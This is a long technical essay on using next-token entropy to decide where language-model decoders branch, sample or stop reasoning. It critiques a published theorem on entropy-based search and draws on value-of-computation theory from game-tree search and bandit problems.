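# Next-token entropy as a signal for when a language model should explore or commit

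## What next-token entropy measures and what it is used to decide

A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Next-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads that probability. It is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when many tokens share it. Researchers have built methods that measure entropy as the model generates text and use it to decide how to continue. Where entropy is low, these methods commit to the most likely continuation. Where it is high, they sample more freely, try several continuations, or let the model reason for longer. They all assume that high entropy marks a choice worth exploring, but it can also occur where several continuations would serve equally well, and the extra computation then does not improve the text.

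### From probabilities to text

Language models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule, which is chosen separately from the model, then picks a token. The program appends that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token or the process reaches a set limit.

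Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) gives the usual objection that the best local choice can rule out a better continuation later, and that the text may become repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p (0.9, say), rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and draws from that set.

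Other methods generate more than one text. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial texts at every step and keeps the ones with the highest total log-probability. Best-of-n generates n complete answers and returns the one a scoring rule ranks highest, while majority voting returns the most common final answer. A process reward model is a separate model that scores partial solutions step by step, so a search can abandon a weak solution before it is complete.

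These methods use very different amounts of computation, so a fair test needs an equal-budget comparison, in which each method may use the same amount, counted in tokens, expansions or time. Many tests measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k favours variety, since k identical attempts score no better than one.

### Measures of spread

The surprise of a token with probability p is −log p, which is zero for a certain token and large for an improbable one. Entropy is the average surprise of a token drawn from the distribution, H = −Σ p log p. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Some methods divide H by log V to get a number between 0 and 1. *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024) points out that real models often cannot reach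 the maximum, so the top of that scale may go unused.

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is easier to picture. It is the effective number of options, meaning the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. Many papers call it perplexity.

Two simpler measures are the probability of the most likely token and the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the two most likely tokens. *HARP* (2024), which uses entropy to decide when a model should do extra computation on a token, rejects a related measure based on the top two probabilities because it may miss subtler hesitation. The same objection applies to the margin, which is zero whether two tokens are tied for most likely or a thousand are.

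Varentropy is the variance of a token's surprise, −log p, under the next-token distribution. The term comes from data compression, where Kontoyiannis and Verdú (2012), in *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths*, used it to describe how far the length of an optimally compressed file deviates from the length that entropy predicts. A distribution can have high entropy and zero varentropy. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, give the example of a uniform choice among K tokens, which has entropy log K but zero varentropy because every token has the same surprise.

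Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses base 2. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, describe entropy as an expected number of bits but leave the base out of their formula. A threshold of 1 is the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens if measured in bits, but among about 2.7 if measured in nats, so comparing thresholds across papers requires knowing which unit each one uses. Values here are in nats unless bits are stated.

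### Two distributions compared

Suppose distribution A gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. Both have a surprise of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so the entropy is also 0.69 nats. The surprises are equal, so the varentropy is zero, and so is the margin.

In distribution B, one token has probability 0.5 and each of 1,000 others has probability 0.0005. The likely token has a surprise of 0.69, and each of the others has a surprise of 7.60. Each value occurs in half of all draws, so the entropy is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 7.60 = 4.15 nats. Both values are 3.45 from that average, so the varentropy is 3.45², or about 11.9. The margin is log(0.5/0.0005) = log 1,000, or about 6.9.

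| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 0.69 nats (1 bit) | 4.15 nats (5.98 bits) |
| Effective number of options | 2 | 63 |
| Entropy divided by log V, for V = 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Margin | 0 | 6.9 |
| Varentropy | 0 | 11.9 |
| Tokens needed to cover 95% of the probability | 2 | 901 |
| Second-order Rényi entropy | 0.69 nats | 1.39 nats |
| Entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, rescaled | 0.69 nats | 0.15 nats |

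Suppose distribution A splits its probability evenly between two tokens, while B gives 50% to one token and 0.05% to each of 1,000 others. Their top-token probabilities are the same, but B has much higher entropy, while A has the smaller margin because its two tokens are tied. Which one counts as more uncertain depends on what the measure is used to decide. If the model explores by branching on the likeliest tokens, two branches cover every possibility in A. Ten branches in B cover only 50.45% of the probability, barely more than the top token alone, because B's high entropy comes from a long tail of individually negligible tokens.

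The last three rows of the table come from alternatives that researchers have tried. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) count the tokens inside the top 95% of probability and call the result the rollout branching factor. This count makes B look even wider than exp(H) does. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues that Shannon entropy suits language models poorly because their vocabularies are very large and have heavy tails, and it uses the second-order Rényi entropy, −log Σ p², instead. Squaring the probabilities nearly removes the tail's contribution, which leaves B with about four effective options instead of 63.

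The choice in the final row makes papers hardest to compare. *EAGer* (2025) computes entropy over only the K most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled, and calls this a strong approximation to the entropy of the full vocabulary. With K = 20, this leaves A's entropy unchanged but cuts B's from 4.15 nats to 0.15, which reverses their order. B is an extreme case chosen to show the problem, and the approximation should be good when the tokens outside the top K have little total probability. But researchers who use commercial models often have no alternative. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed only the 20 most probable tokens, and that this should make its entropy estimates slightly too low.

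Decoding settings also affect the entropy. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) computes entropy after top-p truncation, with p = 0.9 in its main experiments, which would lower B's entropy to 3.66 nats. Temperature has a stronger effect on B. At a temperature of 0.5, the most likely token in B has 99.9% of the probability and the entropy falls to about 0.015 nats, whereas A's entropy stays at 0.69 nats at every temperature.

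Varentropy is often confused with the variance of the entropy. Evans and colleagues, for example, describe Entropix, an open-source sampler from 2024, as using "the variance of the entropy". Varentropy is measured at a single position in a text, while the variance of the entropy measures how much entropy changes from one position to another. If every position had distribution B, the entropy would never vary, but the varentropy would be 11.9 at every position. *Fundamental Limits of Lossless Data Compression with Side Information* (2019) shows that, across many contexts, the overall variance of surprise is the average varentropy plus the variance of the entropy. For a text in which half the positions have distribution A and half have B, the average varentropy is about 6.0 and the variance of the entropy is about 3.0.

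### Three reasons for high entropy

No measure in the table accounts for what the tokens mean. High entropy has at least three possible causes, and each calls for a different response.

Next-token entropy can be high because the model has interchangeable ways to word the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use the example of a model that divides its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". The first word is uncertain, but both sentences state the same fact, so exploring both produces the same answer twice.

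A second source of high entropy is a real choice between solution strategies. In a mathematical argument, the next token may determine whether the text goes on to assume something, split the problem into cases or check an earlier step. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls such high-entropy positions "forks" and reports that words like "suppose", "however" and "since" are among the tokens with the highest average entropy. The exploration methods are meant for this case. A connective alone is weak evidence of a fork, though, because the model may only be choosing between synonyms such as "thus" and "so".

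The third is ignorance. In an example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), which measured entropy over repeated answers instead of tokens, gives more direct evidence that missing information raises entropy. As the experimenters removed context from the questions, entropy rose steadily, closely tracking the loss of accuracy. Supplying the full context eliminated about 80% of the entropy. More samples from a model that lacks a fact mostly yield more guesses, which help only if something else, such as a document or a checking program, can pick out the right one.

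Statisticians often divide uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric, which is inherent in the data. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) observes that next-token entropy cannot separate the two because it does not depend on what the tokens mean. Even separating them perfectly would not account for the forks. For example, a model may know two sound methods for the same problem, so it lacks no knowledge, but its choice between them may still determine how much work follows.

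### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to address the problem of interchangeable wording. It is the entropy computed over groups of answers that mean the same thing. They sample several complete answers to a question and use a smaller language model to group those that entail each other. They then add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the totals. In their example, "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats when these are treated as three separate answers, and falls to 0.33 nats when the first two are merged into a group with probability 0.9.

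Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on a larger scale in 2024, as a detector of wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy computed from the probabilities of the token sequences. AUROC here is the chance that the measure ranks a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, so a useless measure would score 0.5. The gap suggests that variation in phrasing had obscured much of the signal. The method does not catch errors that a model makes consistently, because consistent answers fall into one group whether or not they are true.

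It also depends on how the answers are grouped. In one of their examples, the model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, and the procedure counted these as different answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that this kind of failure is widespread. Entailment models gave pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length an average similarity of only 0.29. A model they trained to compare answers raised the mean AUROC to 0.76, from 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

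Semantic entropy has two drawbacks for deciding what to do at each token. First, it needs several complete answers, ten per question in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, whereas next-token entropy takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the probabilities. Second, when answers are grouped by their final result, two different solution methods that both give 12 fall in the same group. This is sensible for judging whether to trust the answer, but it hides the choice between methods. Decoding methods have mostly kept to next-token entropy, and so cannot distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about substance.

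### What entropy is used to control

Methods of this kind use entropy to make four decisions, one of which is how to sample the next token. In an experiment, Wang and colleagues used one temperature at positions where entropy exceeded a threshold of 0.672 and another everywhere else. If the threshold is in nats, it is just below 0.69, the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The model still produces a single text, and entropy affects only how random each draw is.

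Another decision is whether to branch, or continue the same partial text in two or more ways. Some methods branch whenever entropy crosses a threshold. Evans and colleagues instead increase the number of branches with entropy. They multiply a maximum by H/log V, round down, and always keep at least one branch. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum of ten, this rule gives distribution A one branch and distribution B three. In A it drops a token as probable as the one it keeps, and in B two of the three branches go to tokens with a probability of 0.05% each. The method can also compute entropy over a truncated set of tokens, which would change these figures.

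Entropy can also determine where to branch when revising an existing text on a limited budget. The algorithm in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) divides the text into blocks and skips any block in which no position exceeds the entropy threshold. It regenerates each remaining block from a point at or shortly before a high-entropy position. It may start earlier because resampling at the high-entropy position itself tends to reproduce similar uncertainty.

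The last decision is when to stop reasoning. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and this takes much of the computation. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) uses the entropy after the marker that closes the reasoning to judge whether the model can answer early. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* instead uses a threshold to start additional reasoning, interrupting ordinary generation when entropy is high. Results from Gwak and colleagues give some support to reading falling entropy as a sign of convergence. They averaged token entropy over each step of solutions to problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. In correct solutions the average fluctuated at first and then decayed towards zero, while in incorrect ones it stayed flat and noisy, with occasional sharp spikes.

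## The theoretical case for searching more where entropy is high

Evans and colleagues, who describe most existing branching rules as ad hoc, offer the most explicit mathematical argument for searching more where entropy is high. Their decoding method, EDEN, opens more branches as entropy rises. They state a theorem that such a rule finds higher-probability text than any fixed number of branches does with the same total computation. Several steps of the proof do not hold, but it is still worth following closely because the errors show what besides entropy determines how much to search at each position.

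### Token choice as a noisy comparison

The analysis assumes that the decoder is looking for the continuation with the highest total log-probability. The value of a candidate token i is then

V(i) = log p(i) + OPT(i),

where p(i) is the token's probability and OPT(i) is the log-probability of the best text that could follow it. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 but its best continuation has probability 0.1, while another token has probability 0.4 and a best continuation with probability 0.5. The totals are 0.06 and 0.20, so the less likely token is the better choice, and greedy decoding would miss it. The gap in value between the two, written Δ, is log(0.20/0.06), or 1.20.

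The decoder does not know OPT and has to estimate it. Evans and colleagues assume that m units of computation give each candidate an estimated value whose error has a variance proportional to 1/m, with large errors about as rare as under a normal distribution. An inferior candidate then overtakes the best one with probability at most exp(−cmΔ²), where the constant c depends on the noise. Adding this up over all the inferior candidates limits the probability of a mistake:

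P(mistake) ≤ Σ exp(−c m Δ(i)²).

This standard result is correct under the assumption. More candidates and smaller gaps both make mistakes more likely, but the gaps matter far more. Halving every gap quadruples the computation needed for the same reliability, while doubling the number of equally strong rivals only requires cmΔ² to rise by log 2.

The noise assumption fits a decoder that tries each candidate repeatedly, for example by sampling many continuations and averaging their scores. EDEN instead takes the most likely tokens at a position and scores each partial text by its log-probability so far. Opening another branch adds a candidate but doesn't make the estimates for the others less noisy, so even a correct theorem about m would not apply to the number of branches without a further step.

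### Entropy and the number of plausible tokens

Evans and colleagues bring entropy into the argument by starting from a correct inequality, p₁ ≥ exp(−H), where p₁ is the probability of the most likely token and H is the entropy. The inequality holds because H is the average surprise, which cannot be smaller than the smallest surprise, −log p₁. At an entropy of 0.1 nats, for instance, the most likely token must have a probability of at least 90%.

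They then count a token as plausible if its probability is at least exp(−H/ε), for some ε between 0 and 1. They correctly use Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be many times its average, to show that the plausible tokens together have at least 1 − ε of the probability. From this they wrongly conclude that there are at least (1 − ε)exp(H/ε) plausible tokens. For a fair coin, exp(H) is 2, so with ε = 0.1 there would have to be at least 0.9 × 2¹⁰, or 921.6, plausible outcomes, but a coin has only two.

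The lemma's inequality is reversed. Each plausible token has a probability of at least exp(−H/ε), and probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so there are at most exp(H/ε) plausible tokens. For the coin, this upper limit is 1,024, which is correct but very loose. Distribution B from the previous section, with one token at 50% and 1,000 others at 0.05% each, also contradicts the original lemma. With ε = 0.5, all 1,001 of its tokens count as plausible, but the original lemma implies at least 2,000. The corrected upper limit is 4,000.

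The case for branching depends on high entropy implying that many tokens are worth exploring. The corrected lemma supports only a different claim, that low entropy implies few plausible tokens.

Fano's inequality, a classic result in information theory, makes it possible to work out how high entropy can go while one token remains the clear favourite. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) gives it as a relation between entropy and the error rate of a guess. If the guess is always the most likely token, the error rate is 1 − p₁, and the inequality becomes

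H ≤ h(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁) log(V − 1),

where V is the size of the vocabulary and h(q) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities q and 1 − q. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a top token at 90%, entropy can be as high as 1.48 nats. That is 4.4 effective options, more than an even choice among four tokens would give. With the top token at 50%, entropy can reach 6.45 nats, or about 630 effective options.

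### Entropy and the margin

The next lemma concerns the margin between the two most likely tokens. The runner-up can have at most the probability that the top token leaves over, 1 − p₁, so the margin is at least log(p₁/(1 − p₁)). Combining this with p₁ ≥ exp(−H) gives

margin ≥ −log(exp(H) − 1).

The derivation is sound, and the result is informative when entropy is low. At 0.1 nats the margin is at least 2.25, so the top token is at least 9.5 times as likely as the runner-up. At 0.5 nats the guaranteed ratio falls to 1.5. The bound reaches zero at log 2 (0.69 nats) and is useless above that, where it is negative, because a margin is never negative.

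The margin does not always shrink as entropy rises, although it is zero at maximum entropy, which only a uniform distribution reaches. Distribution B has both a higher entropy and a larger margin than distribution A, the even choice between two tokens. This contradicts the stronger conclusion that Evans and colleagues draw, that the margin shrinks to zero as entropy rises to its maximum and that entropy therefore determines both the number of candidates and the separation between them.

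A more extreme distribution gives one token 10% and spreads the rest evenly over 99,999 others. Its entropy is 10.7 nats, or 93% of the maximum, and its margin is 9.3. A rule based on entropy would search here more than almost anywhere else, even though every other token has less than a ten-thousandth of the top token's probability.

### From the margin to a search budget

The gap in value also depends on what follows each token. Evans and colleagues assume that if the model's next predictions after two tokens are similar, the best continuations from them have similar log-probabilities:

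|OPT(i) − OPT(j)| ≤ Λ d(i, j).

Here d is a distance between the two predicted distributions, such as total variation, which runs from 0 to 1. Λ is a constant that can grow with the length of text still to come. With i\* standing for the best token, they define an effective gap,

Δeff = the minimum over i ≠ i\* of [log p₁ − log p(i) − Λ d(i, i\*)],

as a cautious estimate of the true gap. They claim that it falls as entropy rises, and that a budget of order log(exp(H)/δ)/Δeff² keeps the probability of a mistake below δ. Together these would make the required budget increase with entropy.

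The assumption about continuations is strong because it is based only on the distribution of the next token. A model solving a problem might write either "3" or "4" as an intermediate result, and almost certainly put a full stop after it. The next-token distributions after "3" and "4" are then nearly identical, so the assumption requires the best continuations to be almost equally probable, no matter how much the rest of the solution differs.

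To test the assumption, Evans and colleagues made small random changes to the numerical representations of 100 prompts. They compared the resulting shift in the next-token distribution with the change in the log-probability of a continuation. The fitted slope was about 0.04, and the 95th percentile of the individual ratios was about 1.5. These low values are evidence that the model responds smoothly to small changes to a prompt. They are much weaker evidence that it responds smoothly when one token is replaced by another, since different tokens can lead to different continuations.

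A more serious problem is that the guarantee, which requires a positive effective gap, covers only positions where search cannot improve the choice. The effective gap is defined so that it can be positive only where the most likely token is already the best one. If another token is best, the most likely token is among the rivals over which the minimum is taken, and its term is log p₁ − log p₁ − Λd, which cannot exceed zero. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the true gap is 1.20. The assumption requires Λd to be at least log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, so the effective gap is −1.61 or lower. The budget formula squares this number and still returns a positive budget, but the guarantee no longer applies. Where the effective gap is positive, the assumption is already enough to prove that the greedy choice is right.

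The same flaw affects the explicit limit on regret, which is the total value lost by choosing tokens other than the best ones. The limit requires the effective gap to stay above some positive Δmin at every step. A budget proportional to (log T)/Δmin² per step then keeps expected regret bounded for a text of up to T tokens, but greedy decoding already has no regret under that condition. The budget is also the same at every step, whatever the entropy, so this result gives no reason to prefer an adaptive rule to a fixed one.

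The effective gap also doesn't have to fall as entropy rises. If Λd is 1.5 for every pair of tokens, the effective gap is −1.5 for distribution A and 5.4 for distribution B, although B has far more entropy. In an appendix on other ways of scoring text, Evans and colleagues list a gap that falls with entropy as a condition the scoring rule must meet. In the main theorem, too, it is better described as an assumption about how language models behave, and only measurement can establish how often it is true.

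### The optimal budget for near-ties

Suppose the assumption holds, so that higher entropy always means more candidates and smaller gaps. The conclusion still does not follow. Evans and colleagues limit the error at each step by A exp(−κm), where A is roughly the number of candidates and κ = cΔeff² is the rate at which computation reduces the error. They then minimise the sum over all steps for a fixed total budget. At the minimum, one more unit of computation must reduce the sum by the same amount, λ, at every step that receives any. Setting Aκ exp(−κm) equal to λ and solving for m gives

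m\* = max(0, (1/κ) log(Aκ/λ)),

with the zero included because a budget cannot be negative. Their proof states that m\* increases as κ falls. The factor 1/κ does increase, but log(Aκ/λ) decreases, and for small κ the decrease wins. The budget peaks at κ = eλ/A, where e is about 2.718, and reaches zero at κ = λ/A.

The table shows the budgets for A = 2, λ = 0.01 and c = 1.

| κ | Gap | Budget that minimises mistakes | Budget that minimises lost value |
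|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 30 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 69 | 0 |
| 0.006 | 0.077 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |

As two options get closer, the ideal budget first rises, because a finer comparison needs more evidence. It peaks at about 74 units and then falls to zero, since a unit of computation does so little to separate the options that it is increasingly better used at another position.

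The drop in the ideal budget does not depend on the error formula being only an upper limit, which exceeds 1 for the closest options in the table. If the error in the estimated difference between two options is normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√m, the exact probability of a mistake gives ideal budgets of about 4.5, 12, 3.8 and 2.0 for gaps of 1, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.071, again with λ = 0.01. The budget still rises and then falls as the gap narrows, but it now shrinks gradually instead of stopping at a cut-off.

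The last column of the table corrects a mismatch in the proof. The theorem is about regret, but the proof minimises a sum that counts every mistake equally. Choosing the worse of two options that differ by 0.1 adds only 0.1 to the regret. When each mistake is weighted by its gap, the budget reaches zero at a gap of 0.17, where the better option still leads to text about 19% more probable. If two continuations are exactly equal in value, searching between them is not worthwhile. Interchangeable wordings, one of the causes of high entropy, can come close to this case.

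Evans and colleagues also claim that any rule giving more computation to steps with higher entropy beats equal allocation whenever entropy varies. A text with two steps is a counterexample. Suppose the low-entropy step has A = 1.5 and κ = 1, the high-entropy step has A = 2 and κ = 0.001, and the total budget is 10 units.

| Units for the low-entropy step | Units for the high-entropy step | Sum of the error limits |
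|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.534 |
| 6.6 | 3.4 | 1.995 |

The optimal split, in the bottom row, favours the low-entropy step. Any split that favours the high-entropy step does worse than an equal split.

When the budget grows to 100 units, the optimum shifts to giving about 6.7 to the low-entropy step and the rest to the other. As the budget increases, λ falls and the cut-off moves to closer options, so the ordering that the theorem requires emerges when computation is plentiful. However, adaptive methods are meant to save computation, and EDEN's main experiments allowed at most five branches at a position. Even with a very large budget, an increasing rule can do worse than an equal split. For example, if κ is 1 at one step and 0.5 at another, giving them 1% and 99% of the budget leaves too little for the easier step.

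ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2026. Evans and colleagues repeat the guarantee in the abstract on the conference's website, and the listing includes no correction.

The argument for uneven allocation still holds. If one more unit of computation would help more at one position than at another, moving a unit from the second to the first reduces the total error. Equal allocation is best only if an extra unit would help equally everywhere, which is unlikely in text that mixes routine words with difficult decisions. But uneven allocation requires a way to predict where computation will help, and the mathematics does not establish that entropy predicts this.

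The theory most strongly supports saving computation where entropy is close to zero, because the top token is then certain to be much more probable than any other as the next token. The runner-up could still be the better choice if its best continuation were sufficiently more probable than the top token's. At 0.1 nats, the top token is at least 9.5 times as probable as the runner-up, so the runner-up's best continuation would have to be more probable by a factor larger than the actual ratio between the two tokens.

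### More probable text and better text

Even a repaired theorem would only be about probability. Evans and colleagues promise "better (i.e. more probable)" continuations, but more probable text is not always better. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs* (2026) discusses why randomly sampled text often seems better than text from beam search, although beam search finds more probable text. Its explanation is that nearly all long samples from a distribution have an average surprise close to the entropy, so the single most probable sequence is unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but real sequences nearly always contain many tails. Similarly, highly predictable text conveys little information.

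This objection is strongest for open-ended writing. Evans and colleagues tested mathematics, programming and science, where they expect confidence to be more desirable, and they acknowledge that likelihood may be the wrong goal for creative work. They also tried adding scores from a process reward model to the log-probability. Accuracy on 50 mathematics problems rose from 32% to 36%, a difference of two problems, which is too small to settle whether likelihood was limiting the method.

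Li et al. (2026) argue in *Sample Smart, Not Hard* that, to improve correctness, a decoder should instead sample less where its tokens are likely to be wrong. One of their methods takes the most likely token whenever confidence is very low, which is often where EDEN would open the most branches. They report consistent gains on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because a sampler keeps its single random draw, whereas a search can compare several candidates and discard the bad ones. Searching could therefore help at the same positions where random sampling hurts, provided that the search has a reliable way to identify the better candidate.

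With another objective, the best rule may not respond to the entropy of individual positions. *Temperature Sampling is Entropy-Optimal*, by Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues, aims to avoid repetitive text by maximising the total entropy of the distributions from which the decoder samples, while limiting the average surprise of the chosen tokens under the original model. If the decoder knows all the model's distributions in advance, the best solution uses one temperature for the entire text. Because a single limit covers the whole text, the decoder trades surprise for variety at the same rate at every position, whether its entropy is high or low. If the distributions arrive one at a time, the best temperature can change from step to step to keep the whole text within the limit. The analysis treats later distributions as unaffected by the token chosen now, so it leaves out the main reason to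 search, which is that one choice may lead to a better continuation than another.

*SEMIE*, by the same three researchers as EDEN (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon), criticises branching on token entropy for wasting computation on continuations that differ in wording but mean the same thing. It branches on semantic entropy instead, and states a theorem that this gives lower regret, measured over meanings, than either token-level entropy or a fixed width with equal computation. However, two different solution methods still count as different meanings, so they can produce high semantic entropy even when they are equally likely to succeed and choosing the better one gains almost nothing.

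## Why uncertainty is not the same as value from exploring

Long before language models existed, researchers working on game-playing programs decided which choices to search by estimating how much each step of the search would improve the final decision.

### The value of a computation

A chess program can examine only a small fraction of the possible sequences of moves, so it has to choose which ones to examine before choosing a move. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea of treating the choice of what to examine as its own decision problem to separate proposals by Matheson and I. J. Good in 1968. Russell and Wefald developed the idea in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), and applied it to the board game Othello.

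Suppose a program has an estimated value μ(i) for each option i. If it stops now, it takes the option with the highest estimate. One more computation would change the estimates to μ′(i), and the value of that computation is the expected improvement in the option finally chosen:

value = E[max μ′(i)] − max μ(i).

This is never negative, because the program can always ignore the result. It is zero if no possible result would change the choice, however uncertain the program is. The computation is worth performing if its value, including that of any later computations it makes useful, outweighs the time and compute it uses.

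The value of exploring an option also depends on the other options available. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, another is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the program knows the exact value of a third. If the known option is worth 0, finding out the first option's value raises the expected outcome by 0.25. Finding out the second option's value adds nothing, because the program would choose that option either way. If the known option is worth 1, finding out the first option's value still adds 0.25, but finding out the second's now adds 0.375. Changing only the known option therefore changes which uncertain option is better to investigate. Next-token entropy cannot capture this change, because it describes one position and does not reflect how good the program's current answer is.

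### Computations that pay off only together

A single trial can be worth nothing even when several trials would be worthwhile. Suppose a program has two ways to continue. One has a known success rate of 0.70, and the other has an unknown success rate, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. In the model that Hay and colleagues use, the estimate for the unknown option after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at 0.50. One success raises it to 0.67, still below 0.70, and one failure lowers it. Neither result would change the program's choice, so a single trial has zero value.

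If two trials both succeed, which has probability 1/3, the estimate rises to 0.75. Two trials are therefore worth 1/3 × 0.05, or about 0.017. Ten trials are worth about 0.036, and knowing the true success rate would be worth 0.045.

A myopic rule values each computation as if it were the last. Here it would stop at once, however little computation each trial took. Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic rule never continues when the best possible rule would stop, so its only stopping error is to stop too early. In their simulations with 25 options, its performance levelled off once no single trial could change the choice. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2012) describes the same problem in Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many possible continuations. Each simulation's result falls within a fixed range, so one more simulation often cannot change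 which move looks best.

Some computations are useful mainly because of the choices they open up. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, imagine two rooms, one with two boxes of money and one with five. A person chooses a room and may keep one box from it. The rooms are equally good if the person has to pick a box blindly, but the room with five is better if they can look inside the boxes after entering. For example, if the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of two boxes contains 67 on average and the best of five contains 83.

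A line of reasoning may deserve exploration because it leads to several methods that the model can test, even if its average success rate is no higher than that of the alternatives. This is a good argument for exploring some positions whose immediate value is zero. But exploring them helps only if the later methods differ in quality and the program can identify the better ones, and the entropy of the first choice measures neither.

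### Regret during a search and after it

The cost of a bad trial depends on whether anyone has to live with its result. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a medical trial for a severe disease, where each patient given the worse treatment suffers, with tests of several formulas for a skin cream, where what matters is the formula the company finally sells. They measure the first kind of loss by cumulative regret and the second by simple regret:

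cumulative regret = Σ (μ\* − μ(Iₜ)), simple regret = μ\* − μ(J).

Here μ\* is the expected reward of the best option, Iₜ is the option tried in round t, and J is the option recommended at the end. Searching for a solution usually resembles the skin-cream case, since a failed branch uses computation but doesn't make the answer worse. The regret in EDEN's theorem is a sum of simple regrets, one for each token the decoder keeps.

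Bubeck and colleagues prove that the two goals conflict. If a rule guarantees cumulative regret of order ε(n) after n trials, then for any three or more yes-or-no options with different success rates below 1, there is an ordering of the options for which

expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) exp(−D ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best two options and D is a constant. The proof considers the case in which the best and worst options have both failed every trial so far, so that nothing distinguishes them. The fewer trials a rule gives to options that look poor, the more likely this becomes.

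UCB, the standard rule for keeping cumulative regret low, tries the option with the highest optimistic estimate. Its cumulative regret grows only like log n, where n is the number of trials, so by the theorem, its simple regret can't fall faster than a power of n. Dividing the trials equally among the options makes simple regret fall exponentially. This comparison applies when n is large. Bubeck and colleagues also show that rules designed for low cumulative regret can do better when n is small or moderate.

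The distinction matters in practice. Hay and colleagues modified a program for the board game Go so that it chose which first move to simulate based on the estimated value of the simulation, and saved unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won up to 64% of games against the version that used the usual bandit rule.

### Information about the answer and value for the decision

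One defence of entropy-based search is that uncertain places offer the most information. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, works out when the computation that gains the most information is also the one that improves the decision most. Z is the unknown quantity, such as the correct answer, and Y is the observation that a computation produces. The information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the probability distribution over Z after observing Y. The value, as before, is the expected fall in the loss from the final decision, assuming that the program stops after this computation.

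The value from exploring equals the expected reduction in entropy if the final output is a probability forecast q of Z and the loss is −log q(Z). The best forecast is then the program's own beliefs about Z, and its expected loss is the entropy of those beliefs, so any fall in expected entropy lowers expected loss by the same amount.

Most searches return one answer instead of a forecast, so the more natural loss is simple regret, the value of the best option minus the value of the chosen one. Learning more does not change the expected value of the best option on average, so it can reduce expected regret only by improving the choice. This gives the same formula as in the chess example, and entropy no longer appears in it.

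Tuisov then constructs a problem in which information gain is a very poor guide. The program must guess two independent bits. X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, while W is 1 with probability q. A wrong guess about X incurs a loss of ε/(1 + ε), and a wrong guess about W incurs a loss of 1/(1 + ε). The program can choose to reveal one of the bits, with the same penalty for either. The figures below use q = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

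| | Reveal X | Reveal W |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Probability of guessing wrong otherwise | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of a wrong guess | 0.0099 | 0.990 |
| Value | 0.0050 | 0.0990 |

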